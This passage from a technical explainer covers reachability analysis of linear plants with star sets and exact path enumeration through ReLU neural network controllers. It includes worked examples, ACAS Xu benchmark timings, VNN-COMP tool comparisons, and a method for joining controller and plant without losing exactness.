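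### Two steps of an oscillator

Bak and Duggirala illustrate the method with an oscillator,

$$\dot x = y+u_1,\qquad \dot y=-x+u_2,$$

whose inputs can each take any value from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ at every step. It starts with $x$ between $-6$ and $-5$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Without inputs the state circles the origin clockwise and completes a turn in $2\pi$ time units, so a step of length $\pi/4$ is an eighth of a turn. The two matrices for one step are

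$$e^{Ah}=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&0.707\\-0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&0.293\\-0.293&0.707\end{pmatrix},$$

and $B$ is the identity. After two steps, the start has gone through $e^{2Ah}$, a quarter turn. The first input has gone through $G$ and then $e^{Ah}$, and the second input only through $G$. Joining the three bases gives

$$V=\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc|cc}0&1&0.293&0.707&0.707&0.293\\-1&0&-0.707&0.293&-0.293&0.707\end{array}\right).$$

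The centre is the origin. The six coefficients are the starting values $x_0$ and $y_0$, the first step's inputs $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the second step's inputs $q_1$ and $q_2$. Twelve inequalities bound them. Reading off the rows,

$$\begin{aligned}x&=y_0+0.293p_1+0.707p_2+0.707q_1+0.293q_2,\\ y&=-x_0-0.707p_1+0.293p_2-0.293q_1+0.707q_2.\end{aligned}$$

In each row, the absolute values of the four input coefficients add up to 2. Each input is at most 0.5 in absolute value, so the inputs together can shift either variable by at most 1. They widen the range of $x$ from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,2]$ and the range of $y$ from $[5,6]$ to $[4,7]$.

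We can also use the coefficients to find a starting state and inputs that reach a given state. The value of $x$ is largest when $y_0=1$ and all four inputs are 0.5. From $(-6,1)$, these inputs take the oscillator to $(-3.04,\,5.16)$ after one step and to $(2,6)$ after two. If $x\ge 2$ were unsafe, this starting state and these inputs would be the counterexample.

This oscillator is undamped, so every further step widens both ranges by 0.5 at each end. Eight steps make a full rotation, which returns the square of initial states to its original position, but the reachable set now extends from $-10$ to $-1$ in $x$ and from $-4$ to $5$ in $y$.

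### Keeping the linear programs small

Suppose the unsafe states are those with $v^{\mathsf T}x\ge a$. The check then needs only the largest value of $v^{\mathsf T}x$ over $F_i$, and for a Minkowski sum this is the sum of the separate maxima:

$$\max_{S_1\oplus S_2} v^{\mathsf T}x=\max_{S_1} v^{\mathsf T}x+\max_{S_2} v^{\mathsf T}x .$$

The two sides are equal because each is at least as large as the other. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ attain the two maxima on the right, then $p_1+p_2$ belongs to the sum of the sets, so the left side is at least as large as the right. Conversely, a point $q$ that attains the maximum on the left can be written as $q_1+q_2$ with $q_1\in S_1$ and $q_2\in S_2$. The objective's value at each part is at most the maximum over that part's set, so the right side is at least as large as the left.

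Each step adds only one entry, $e^{Aih}S$, to the list of input terms and leaves the earlier entries unchanged, so the program can keep a running total. Each step requires one small linear program for the new input term and one for the moved start set. Bak and Duggirala credit this observation to earlier work on zonotopes by Girard, Le Guernic and Maler, and note that it holds for any representation of the sets.

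When an unsafe region has several constraints that must hold together, their separate maxima can prove the region unreachable but can't prove it reachable. For example, suppose the oscillator's unsafe states after two steps have both $x\ge1.8$ and $y\ge6.8$. The maxima are 2 and 7, so each constraint can hold by itself. Both can't hold together, because that would require $x+y\ge8.6$, and the largest reachable value of $x+y$ is about 8.41 (7 from the start and 0.707 from each step's inputs). The two maxima need opposite inputs, with $p_1$ and $q_1$ at $0.5$ for $x=2$ and at $-0.5$ for $y=7$. The program declares the step safe if any one maximum falls below its threshold. Otherwise it assembles the full star and solves the large linear program.

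The other saving comes from warm-starting the simplex algorithm, which finds a feasible corner of the constraint polytope and then moves from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The moved start sets of two successive steps have the same predicate, and for small $h$ their basis vectors are almost the same, so the best corner is often the same too. A warm start therefore begins the search from the previous answer. This also works for successive input terms. On a beam model with 349 variables, separate maxima alone brought the running time to 12 minutes, warm starts alone to 4 minutes, and the two together to about 1.4 minutes. On the oscillator, separate maxima saved more time than warm starts.

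### How large a plant can be

Bak and Duggirala built the method into their tool Hylaa and ran it on nine benchmark plants from fields such as civil engineering and robotics. Each run covered 20 time units in 4,000 steps on a desktop computer. Each plant had two versions, one that could reach its unsafe region and one that could not. The table gives running times for seven of the plants.

| Plant | State variables | Safe version | Unsafe version |
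|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 9 | 2.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Building | 49 | 2.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Heat | 201 | 11.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Space-station module | 271 | 1 min 28 s | 1 min 23 s |
| MNA1 | 579 | 4 min 4 s | 3 min 49 s |
| FOM | 1,007 | 4 min 10 s | 1 min 7 s |
| MNA5 | 10,914 | 6 h 23 min | 37 min |

An unsafe run can stop at the first violation, which for MNA5 comes at time 1.92. Three of the nine plants (the beam, FOM and the space-station module) violated their original specifications, which the benchmark's creators had chosen from simulations with constant inputs. When Bak and Duggirala evaluated the plants without time-varying inputs, only the beam violated its original specification, so the other two violations need inputs that change over time.

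Two established tools did worse on the same plants. SpaceEx, which uses support functions, finished only the motor and the building, in 6.8 and 59.8 seconds for the safe versions. Flow\*, which encloses states in polynomials with error bounds, finished only the motor, in over 13 minutes. Bak and Duggirala caution that running times depend heavily on each tool's settings, and they expected better times from the settings that the tools' developers had tuned for a competition. The tools also solve a different problem. They enclose the states at all times, so they can catch a violation between two samples, but they can raise false alarms and give no counterexample.

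The gap between samples can change the result. With steps of 0.1 or 0.05, Hylaa reported the unsafe version of the building model as safe. With steps of 0.01, it found a violation at time 0.07. Each result was correct for the simulations with that step size.

Over-approximation has since become much faster. In *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) proved the safe version of MNA1 in 2.6 seconds, for all instants and for inputs that may vary within a step. Their algorithm also adds up maxima direction by direction. It prepares enclosures for successively doubled step lengths, squaring the matrix exponential instead of recomputing it, and tries the longest step first. If the enclosure touches the unsafe region, it halves the step and tries again. The heat model took 28 steps, compared with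 20,000 for a fixed-step method. They used a different computer and did not run Hylaa, so the times are only roughly comparable. Still, when the reachable states stay far from the unsafe region, an exact analysis of the plant is probably not worth the computation time. It becomes useful when the enclosure still touches the unsafe region at the shortest step, or when an engineer needs a counterexample.

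The largest plant analysed so far has a billion variables. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2019) divides a block into a grid with 1,000 cells along each side and computes the temperature at its centre after part of the block has been heated. Even for a million variables, the full matrix exponential would take up 8 terabytes. But the specification concerns one temperature, and only the heated part's initial temperature is uncertain. If $C$ selects the $o$ quantities in the specification and $E$ spans the $p$ directions in which the initial states vary, the linear program needs only the $o\times p$ matrix $Ce^{At}E$. Computing this matrix takes $p$ simulations, one per column, or $o$ simulations of the transposed system $\dot x=A^{\mathsf T}x$, one per row, whichever is fewer.

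Each simulation from a vector $v$ takes place in the much smaller space spanned by $v, Av, A^2v,\dots$. Each cell exchanges heat only with its neighbours, so nearly all entries of $A$ are zero and multiplying by $A$ takes little computation. $A$ is also symmetric, so the program can discard all but the last few vectors as it goes. Storing all 5,932 vectors, each with a billion numbers, would have taken about 46 terabytes. The run took about 30 hours on a rented machine with 40 processor cores.

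The same method verified the safe version of MNA5, with two outputs and ten uncertain directions at the start, in 3.8 seconds. Neither experiment had time-varying inputs, which would add a Minkowski term at every step. These terms are unavoidable when a controller issues a new command at each step. The shortcut doesn't help with a plant that has a few hundred interacting variables, all uncertain at the start and all relevant to safety.

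### Plants that switch modes

Some plants switch between equations as they run. A drivetrain with play between its gears, for example, behaves differently depending on whether the teeth are in contact. In the usual model, each mode has an affine differential equation, an invariant (the region where the plant may stay in that mode) and guards (the regions where it may switch to another). In *Rigorous Simulation-Based Analysis of Linear Hybrid Systems*, Bak and Duggirala extend the star method to such plants without time-varying inputs. They simulate the plant for at least one step in each mode it enters and check invariants and guards only at sampling instants, which keeps every update affine.

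Cutting each reachable set with the invariant separately can keep states that the plant can't reach without leaving the mode. Take the oscillator without inputs and let the invariant be $0\le y\le5.1$. The start $(-6,0)$ leads to $(0,6)$ after a quarter turn, which breaks the invariant, and to $(6,0)$ after half a turn, where $y$ is back within bounds. Separate cuts would keep $(6,0)$. Because a star's coefficients keep their meaning from step to step, the program can add the inequalities from each cut to the predicates of all later stars, which removes the start $(-6,0)$ and everything that follows from it. Many of these inequalities are redundant. In the finest run on this example, deleting them reduced the predicate from 1,148 constraints to 45.

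Exact analysis is harder when the plant switches modes. The reachable set usually overlaps a guard for several steps in a row, and each overlap starts a new star in the next mode, so the number of stars can grow exponentially over several switches. Tools therefore generally merge the stars into one larger set, as *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) does, but this loses accuracy. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) shows that the states on a guard often form a highly non-convex set even for very simple linear dynamics, so a convex enclosure can be far too large.

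Bak and Duggirala merge the stars temporarily. The program follows the merged set until it touches a guard, then splits the group in half and checks each half, repeating this until only original stars switch modes. They also model unsafe states as a mode, so a merged set alone can never produce an "unsafe" verdict. On a drivetrain model with ten variables, following every star separately took 113 seconds, while temporary merging took 26. With permanent merging, the analysis never finished because the enlarged sets kept switching back to a mode that the real drivetrain had left for good. The advantage of temporary merging shrinks for larger models because merged sets there tend to hit a guard almost at once. With 42 variables, it took 516 seconds, compared with 673 for following every star separately.

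### What free inputs prove about a neural controller

If every command of a neural controller lies in $\Omega$ and is applied under a zero-order hold, the free-input analysis covers every run of the closed loop, so the closed loop's reachable sets satisfy $R_i\subseteq F_i$. If no $F_i$ up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe at every sampling instant up to the horizon for every such controller.

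This free-input test doesn't use the network's internals, so it works equally well with tanh neurons, a million neurons, or weekly retraining. It also avoids the NP-hardness of analysing a ReLU network, and the size of its linear programs grows only linearly with the number of steps.

The analysis requires only one guarantee about the controller, that its commands stay in $\Omega$ for every state the loop can reach. Hardware or software that clips the command to a fixed range within $\Omega$ provides this guarantee. Without clipping, it requires proven bounds on the network's output over a region that contains all reachable states. The largest command seen in testing does not prove such a bound, because untested states may produce larger commands.

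The analysis covers only disturbances that stay constant within a step, so a gust of wind that rises and falls between two samples may push the plant to a state outside $F_i$.

The test is most likely to succeed on plants that damp their inputs. Suppose a plant follows $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k+u_k$ with commands between $-1$ and $1$ and starts with $x$ between $-2$ and $2$. Then $|x_{k+1}|\le0.5\cdot2+1=2$, so $x$ stays in this range forever. If the unsafe states are those with $|x|\ge3$, every controller is safe. The undamped oscillator instead adds up its inputs, so $x$ can reach $-10$ after a full turn under free inputs, although $|x|$ never exceeds about 6.1 with a network that always outputs zero.

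If the braking car's acceleration can be anything from $-12.5$ to $0$ m/s², the worst case is a car that starts 97 m from the obstacle at 25.5 m/s and never brakes. It covers 1.7 m per step, so after 57 steps it is still 0.1 m short of the obstacle. The test therefore proves that no controller can cause a collision in the first 57 steps (3.8 seconds), but it reports a violation at step 58.

In the counterexample the car never brakes, but in Tran and colleagues' simulated run the trained controller braked and stopped the car in time. A violation under free inputs therefore does not prove that the closed loop is unsafe, because the network may never issue those commands in those states. An engineer can test this by running the real controller from the same starting state. If the car crashes, the violation is real. If it stops in time, the run shows safety only from that start, and a proof for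 all starts must tie each command to the state the network read.

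## Enumerating the paths through a ReLU controller

To rule out commands that the network never gives, an analysis has to work out how the network's command depends on the state. Path enumeration does this for one pass through the controller by pushing a set of states through the network and splitting the set in two wherever a neuron could be on for some states and off for others. Within each final piece, every neuron is either always on or always off, so the network is a single affine function there and the possible commands form a star set.

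### The algorithm

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduced the method in their 2019 paper on star sets and ReLU networks. Bak and colleagues restated it a year later as a loop over a waiting list. Each entry on the list is a star set together with the layer and neuron it has reached, and at first the only entry is the set of network inputs. The program takes an entry off the list and moves it through the network:

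1. At the start of a layer, it applies the weights and biases as an affine map.
2. For the next neuron $n$, it works out whether the neuron's input $x_n$ can be positive, negative or both over the set.
3. If $x_n$ is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If $x_n$ is never positive, the ReLU outputs zero, so the program sets the $n$-th entry of the centre $c$ and the $n$-th row of the basis matrix $V$ to zero.
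4. If both signs occur, it splits the set. One copy gets the constraint $x_n\ge 0$ and otherwise stays as it is. The other gets $x_n\le 0$, and its $n$-th coordinate becomes zero. Both copies still have the later neurons ahead of them.
5. After the last layer, it tests the set against the unsafe outputs. If they overlap, the program reports "unsafe" and stops.

If the list runs empty without an overlap, the verdict is "safe".

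### A network with two hidden neurons

Give the slow car a controller with two inputs, the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and two hidden neurons whose inputs are

$$z_1 = v-d+1,\qquad z_2 = 2v-d-1.5 .$$

The output is the acceleration $a=-2\max(0,z_1)-2\max(0,z_2)$, so the second neuron adds extra braking at high speed. The states again fill the square from 2 to 3 m and from 1 to 2 m/s, written as $d=2+\alpha_1$ and $v=1+\alpha_2$ with both coefficients between 0 and 1. The first layer's affine map gives

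$$z_1=-\alpha_1+\alpha_2,\qquad z_2=-1.5-\alpha_1+2\alpha_2 .$$

Over the square, $z_1$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, so the program splits the set along the diagonal $\alpha_1=\alpha_2$.

In the half where neuron 1 is on ($\alpha_2\ge\alpha_1$), $z_2$ runs from $-1.5$ to $0.5$. Both signs occur again, so the program splits a second time, along $2\alpha_2-\alpha_1=1.5$.

In the half where neuron 1 is off, $z_2$ runs from $-2.5$ to $-0.5$. Neuron 2 is off everywhere in this half, so there is nothing to split, and its coordinate becomes zero. Three of the four conceivable patterns remain:

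| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Corners of the region, as $(d,v)$ | Acceleration | Range of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $(2,1.75),\ (2,2),\ (2.5,2)$ | $3+4\alpha_1-6\alpha_2$ | $-3$ to $-1$ |
| on | off | $(2,1),\ (2,1.75),\ (2.5,2),\ (3,2)$ | $2\alpha_1-2\alpha_2$ | $-1.5$ to $0$ |
| off | off | $(2,1),\ (3,1),\ (3,2)$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| off | on | empty | | |

The fourth pattern requires both $v\le d-1$ and $v\ge(d+1.5)/2$, which is possible only when $d\ge 3.5$ m. No state in this square satisfies both conditions, but the pattern would occur if the input set included the state at 4 m and 3 m/s. The number of paths therefore depends on the input set as well as the network.

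Suppose the specification forbids commands of $-2.4$ m/s² or below because the brakes can't deliver them. Only the set with both neurons on contains such commands. Adding the row $3+4\alpha_1-6\alpha_2\le-2.4$ to its predicate leaves a small triangle of coefficients. These coefficients still describe the original state, so they also give the inputs that violate the specification, which form a triangle with corners $(2,1.9)$, $(2,2)$ and $(2.15,2)$. An LP solver returns one point in this triangle, for example 2 m and 2 m/s, where the network outputs $-3$ m/s².

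The same step works for any network and any polyhedral unsafe set. Each path contributes one polytope of unsafe inputs, possibly empty, and the union of these polytopes is the set of all inputs that cause a violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists a tool, NNV, that can construct and plot this complete set. A program that stops at the first violation has only one counterexample, and collecting them all requires going through every path.

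### Why the answer is exact

Path enumeration is sound, meaning that its "safe" verdicts are always right, and complete, meaning that it always reaches a verdict when given enough time.

Affine maps and cuts are exact on star sets, and setting a coordinate to zero is an affine map. A split loses no states, because every value of $x_n$ is at least zero or at most zero. States with $x_n=0$ end up in both copies, but both ReLU formulas give zero there, so the overlap adds no false outputs. Each step moves a set to a later neuron, so the loop must end, with at most $2^N$ final sets for $N$ neurons. The union of the final sets is exactly the set of outputs the network can produce. It overlaps the unsafe set if and only if some allowed input causes a violation.

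The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Bak and colleagues solve their linear programs in ordinary floating point and make no allowance for rounding.

Empty patterns add almost no computation. The program splits a set only when both signs occur, so it never creates an empty set, and every set that reaches the end belongs to a pattern that some input produces. If there are $P$ such patterns, the program makes at most $NP$ sign tests. It makes fewer in practice, because paths with the same signs at the early neurons share those tests. A sign test can require solving two linear programs, though, so most of the room for improvement is in the tests.

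### The ACAS Xu networks

Bak and colleagues tuned and measured their program on ACAS Xu, a flight-tested system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a 2 GB lookup table. They then compressed the table to 3 MB by training 45 neural networks to imitate it. Two of the variables that describe an encounter, rounded to fixed values, select the network, and the other five are its inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, whose relative sizes determine the advisory.

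The compression is not exact, so the networks need checking. The benchmark has ten properties. Property 3, for instance, requires the network to advise a turn when two aircraft approach each other head-on. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, which makes 180 instances. They concern single advisories and do not address the closed-loop question of whether the aircraft stay apart during an encounter.

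Three hundred neurons have about $2\times10^{90}$ conceivable patterns, but only 338,600 of them occur for property 9 on the one network it applies to. Enumerating those could still take up to 100 million sign tests.

### Making the enumeration fast

In a 2020 experiment, Bak and colleagues added one improvement at a time and ran all 180 instances on a laptop, with a ten-minute limit per instance. None of the improvements changes the set of paths.

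The original code worked through the network layer by layer, much like a breadth-first search, so no set reached the end until nearly all the others were close to it. A depth-first search always continues with the set that is furthest along. For a safe network, the order makes little difference because the program has to follow every path anyway. For an unsafe one, depth-first search often finds a violation early and can stop. Depth-first search solved about 120 instances within the limit, compared with about 90 for breadth-first search. It also needs less memory because it stores fewer half-finished sets at a time.

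The obvious way to run the sign test is to make two copies of the set, add $x_n\ge0$ to one and $x_n\le0$ to the other, and use an LP solver to check whether each copy contains a point. The alternative is to compute the minimum and maximum of $x_n$ over the original set. This gives more information than the test needs, but it avoids copying the set, and the running time fell by about half. Tran and his co-authors had already recommended using bounds in 2019 but did not measure the gain.

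The program can usually skip one of the two bounds by tracking a point in the set as both pass through the network. If $x_n$ is positive at that point, its maximum over the set must also be positive, so only the minimum needs to be computed. When a set splits, the point where the LP found the opposite sign becomes the tracked point of the new half.

In the two-neuron network, the program starts from $\alpha=(0.25,0.75)$, where $z_1=0.5$. Solving one linear program (LP) gives a minimum of $-1$ for $z_1$, at $\alpha=(1,0)$, so a split is needed. The program reuses $(1,0)$ as the starting point for the "off" half. Since $z_2=-2.5$ there, it computes only the maximum of $z_2$, which is $-0.5$, so the second neuron is off throughout that half. In the "on" half, the original point has $z_2=-0.25$, so one LP for the maximum is enough. The program solves three LPs instead of six.

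A zonotope can often settle the sign without an LP, because its range in a given direction is a sum. The program therefore keeps a zonotope around each star set and sends both through the same affine maps. Zonotopes can't represent the cuts, so the program applies the cuts only to the star. The zonotope becomes looser with every split but still contains the star, so if $x_n$ has only one sign over the zonotope, it has the same sign over the star. Otherwise the program uses the tracked point and an LP. It solved about 145 instances with this combination.

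The timing of the sign tests also matters. If ten neurons of a layer split the set before the program gets to neuron $n$, as many as 1,024 sets may each need their own test of $x_n$. If the program instead tests the whole layer right after the affine map, one test can settle the sign of $x_n for all of these sets, because splitting a set can only narrow the range of $x_n$. If both signs are possible, however, the program has to repeat the test in each half after a split. Even with these repeated tests, testing early saved between about a fifth and a little over a third of the time on the harder instances.

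The last improvement tightens the zonotope after each split. The star and the zonotope share a centre and basis, but the star's coefficients range over a polytope and the zonotope's over a box. After a cut, the program uses simple geometry to shrink the box to the smallest one containing the part of the old box that satisfies the new constraint. For example, the split at neuron 2 imposed $2\alpha_2-\alpha_1\ge1.5$. The corner of the unit square that satisfies this by the widest margin is $(0,1)$. From there, $\alpha_1$ can rise to 0.5 or $\alpha_2$ can fall to 0.75 before the inequality fails, so the new box is $[0,0.5]\times[0.75,1]$, an eighth of the old area. Suppose a neuron in a later layer had the input $z_1-0.1$. Over the old box, its input would range from $-1.1$ to $0.9$, and the program would need an LP. Over the new box, the range is $0.15$ to $0.9$, so the neuron is certainly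 on.

Linear programs could find a smaller box by using all the cuts together. For example, $\alpha_1\le\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1+\alpha_2\le1$ together imply $\alpha_1\le0.5$, though either alone permits $\alpha_1=1$. But this takes two linear programs per input dimension after every cut, and on ACAS Xu the cruder method was faster.

The following times, in seconds, show how the improvements added up on three of the instances:

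| Version | Property 1, network 1-1 (safe) | Property 3, network 1-2 (safe) | Property 2, network 4-5 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, with copies | over 600 | 534 | over 600 |
| Depth-first, with copies | over 600 | 533 | 470 |
| Bounds instead of copies | 399 | 233 | 239 |
| Tracked point | 166 | 116 | 97 |
| Tracked point and zonotope | 159 | 65 | 94 |
| Early bounds for the layer | 129 | 50 | 71 |
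| Contracted zonotope | 50 | 43 | 27 |
| All of these on 12 threads | 10 | 9 | 2 |

The zonotope helped little on the property 1 instance until the program contracted it. After many splits, an uncontracted zonotope is probably so much larger than the star that its range nearly always includes zero. Finding the smallest box by linear programming took 65 seconds on that instance, only somewhat longer than the 50 seconds in the table. On the property 3 instance it took 64 seconds, longer than with no contraction.

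On one thread, the finished program solved 166 of the 180 instances within ten minutes, and the other 14 all belong to property 1. On twelve threads it solved all 180, the slowest in 408 seconds. Bak and colleagues describe it as the first method to verify all of them. The paths are independent, so the work divides well among processors. For property 2 on network 4-2, the program followed 484,555 paths in 655 seconds on one laptop thread and in about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. In an earlier evaluation, every tool ran out of memory or exceeded a 55-minute limit on this instance.

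### How it compared in 2020

Property 9 gives the cleanest comparison with the original code, which is part of NNV. Both programs followed the same 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and the new program took 88. The improvements above explain only part of this gap, since the new program is also written in Python instead of Matlab and ran on twelve threads. The threads alone made the two safe instances in the table about five times faster.

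On this property, full enumeration was also faster than tools that avoid enumerating. Neurify, which encloses the outputs in intervals and splits further only where the enclosure is too loose, took 393 seconds. ERAN, which combines zonotopes with mixed-integer programming, took 318 seconds. It benefited from a hand-chosen division of the input space into 6,300 regions, and the reported time excludes the time spent finding that number. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, took more than four hours.

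Path enumeration can be slow when the input set is large. Property 7 allows the network's entire input space, and the program went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation after 5,948 seconds. Neurify took 804 seconds, and NNV and Marabou did not finish.

Coarse approximation is much faster than path enumeration on property 1. The property is violated if the output for "clear of conflict" exceeds 1,500, but on network 1-1, for example, this output never reaches 1, so even a very loose enclosure proves the network safe. Neurify did this in 0.1 seconds. Path enumeration took ten seconds because it follows every path to the end, however far away the unsafe set is. Over all 45 networks, Neurify's slowest run on this property took 47 seconds. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that Neurify does better on this property but call the property strange, since the size of a single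 output has no bearing on which advisory the system picks.

On properties 2 to 4, enumeration was generally faster than Neurify when the analysis took more than about two seconds. Neurify left seven instances of property 2 unsolved after ten minutes, and enumeration solved each in at most 125 seconds.

A single over-approximating star set, without splitting, proved only 68 of the 180 instances. Exact enumeration was also quick on those 68, where the largest difference in runtime was 3.1 seconds against 1.2.

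Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their improvements to one benchmark, though they think other control networks are similar in size and number of inputs. They consider enumeration the wrong approach for image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, except for very small input sets.

### Which verifiers lead now

The field has advanced a lot since then, and neural network verifiers now compete each year in VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, award ten points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part and that alpha-beta-CROWN won, as it had in 2025.

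The tool encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions and carries these bounds through the network on a graphics processor. If the bounds prove the property, no splitting is necessary. Otherwise, the tool fixes a neuron as on in one case and off in the other, and recomputes the bounds for each, a method known as branch and bound. A branch ends as soon as its bounds prove it safe, which settles all its remaining paths together, whereas enumeration has to follow each path separately.

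No entrant in 2026 relied on pure path enumeration. The closest are two tools that grew out of it. One is nnenum, whose exact mode Bak and colleagues measured in 2020. It uses star sets together with several levels of approximation. The other, NNV, first looks for counterexamples by simulation, then tries increasingly tight approximations, and turns to exact analysis last. The table gives the number of instances that they and three leading tools solved on ACAS Xu and on four benchmarks from control:

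| Benchmark | Instances | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, all ten properties | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 | 183 |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks (cersyve) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 | no result |
| Two-input lattice networks (TLL Verify Bench) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
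| Linear models of an aircraft taxiing controller (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, encloses outputs in zonotopes and splits the input set or the neurons when necessary. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also entered nnenum, wrote Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Vibecheck combines star sets with zonotopes, linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

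ACAS Xu no longer separates the best tools, even with a time limit of under two minutes. Tools descended from path enumeration still do well on it. nnenum, for example, proved all 139 safe instances and missed three of the 47 unsafe ones, including one where the organisers counted its answer as wrong. But its times vary much more than PyRAT's. On the 45 instances of property 1, nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds, while PyRAT never took more than three. They also ran on different hardware, nnenum on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and PyRAT on one with a graphics processor.

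The gap is wide on the certificate and stability benchmarks, which are closer to what a control engineer would want to prove. Size alone does not explain it, because the networks have at most a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs. In the certificate benchmark, the input set is the whole bounded state space, as in property 7 of ACAS Xu, and it probably contains very many paths.

The overall ranking is a poorer guide to performance on controllers because it includes many image classifiers. In 2025, NNV finished fifth and nnenum sixth of seven, though Kaulen and colleagues note that the two swap places under another scoring scheme. In 2026, NNV was again fifth and nnenum was eleventh. nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks, and penalties for 54 answers on one language benchmark cancelled nearly all of its points.

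A bound-based tool with branch and bound is now the better first choice for a yes-or-no question about one pass through a controller. But the competition does not require tools to compute the set of outputs, and a tool that settles many paths with one bound never computes that set exactly. A closed-loop analysis needs the set because the plant's next states depend on every command the network can give. Path enumeration produces it as a list of stars, in which each command has the same coefficients as the state that caused it.

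## Joining controller and plant without losing exactness

In each pass through the loop, the network maps the state $x_k$ to a command $u_k$, and the plant then combines the same state with that command to produce the next state, $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$. An analysis that computes the set of states and the set of commands exactly can still get the next states wrong if it doesn't record which command goes with which state.

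### The error in adding the sets separately

Take a plant with one state variable and a controller with one neuron:

$$x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k,\qquad u_k=-\max(0,x_k),\qquad -1\le x_0\le 1 .$$

Left alone, the plant makes any deviation from zero half as large again at every step. The controller corrects only positive deviations, so a positive $x$ moves to $0.5x$ and a negative $x$ to $1.5x$. The exact reachable sets are

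$$R_1=[-1.5,\,0.5],\qquad R_2=[-2.25,\,0.25].$$

The states fill $[-1,1]$, so $1.5x$ ranges over $[-1.5,1.5]$, and the commands fill $[-1,0]$. An analysis that treats the command as independent of the state takes the Minkowski sum of these two ranges, which is $[-2.5,1.5]$. A second step of the same kind gives $[-5.25,2.25]$. The value 1.5 after one step comes from pairing $x=1$ with the command 0, which the network never gives in that state. The value $-2.5$ comes from pairing $x=-1$ with the command for $x=1$.

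Suppose $x\ge1$ is unsafe from step 1 onwards (the start, $x=1$, is already on the limit). The exact sets reach 0.5 and 0.25 at steps 1 and 2, so the system is safe at both. The separate sums reach 1.5 and 2.25, which gives a false alarm at both steps. After ten steps, the exact upper end is about 0.001, while the separate sums put it at 57.7.

The free-input analysis of the plant used the same Minkowski sum and was exact, because in that analysis the command could take any value in any state.

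Cutting the start set into small intervals has limited benefit if the analysis treats commands as independent of the states. For example, the interval $[0.99,1]$ contains only states with the neuron on. Four exact steps shrink it to about $[0.0619,0.0625]$, but four steps with independent commands widen it to about $[-0.13,0.26]$.

Xiang and colleagues made this mistake in an algorithm whose output they call exact. They define the next states correctly, giving each state $x$ its own command $g(x)$, but the algorithm passes on only the set of all commands, stored as polytopes, without recording which state each command came from. Tran and Johnson, who worked on that paper, acknowledged the loss a year later in the braking study. A half-space list could store pairs of state and command instead, but the map from pairs to next states has no inverse, so mapping the list takes a lot of computation.

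### Keeping each command with its state

Tran and colleagues solved the problem with star sets. Let one piece of $R_k$ be the star $(c,V,P)$, so that its states are $x=c+V\alpha$ for all $\alpha$ satisfying $P$. Path enumeration leaves the coefficients alone, so a path ends in a star $(c',V',P')$ with the same $\alpha$, and wherever $P'$ holds, the state $c+V\alpha$ receives the command $c'+V'\alpha$. Putting both into the plant's equation gives

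$$A(c+V\alpha)+B(c'+V'\alpha)=(Ac+Bc')+(AV+BV')\,\alpha .$$

The next piece is the star $(Ac+Bc',\;AV+BV',\;P')$. The basis matrices $AV$ and $BV'$ are added column by column, whereas a Minkowski sum would place them side by side and give the command its own coefficients.

In the example, the start is the star with centre 0, basis 1 and predicate $-1\le\alpha\le1$. The neuron's input is $\alpha$, so the program splits at zero:

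| Neuron | Predicate | State | Command | Next state | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | $0\le\alpha\le1$ | $\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ | $0.5\alpha$ | $[0,\,0.5]$ |
| off | $-1\le\alpha\le0$ | $\alpha$ | $0$ | $1.5\alpha$ | $[-1.5,\,0]$ |

The predicate has to be $P'$, not the old $P$. If both rows used $-1\le\alpha\le1$, each formula would also apply to states that take the other path, and the resulting ranges would be $[-0.5,0.5]$ and $[-1.5,1.5]$.

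At the second step the neuron is on throughout $[0,0.5]$ and off throughout $[-1.5,0]$, so neither piece splits. The next states are $0.25\alpha$ for $0\le\alpha\le1$ and $2.25\alpha$ for $-1\le\alpha\le0$, which together fill $[-2.25,0.25]$.

To prove that this works in general, let $(c'_j,V'_j,P'_j)$ be the control stars that path enumeration produces from $(c,V,P)$. They have these properties:

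- If $\alpha$ satisfies $P$, it satisfies at least one $P'_j$, because a split keeps both sides.
- If $\alpha$ satisfies $P'_j$, it satisfies $P$, because the program only adds constraints.
- If $\alpha$ satisfies $P'_j$, the network's command in the state $c+V\alpha$ is $c'_j+V'_j\alpha$.

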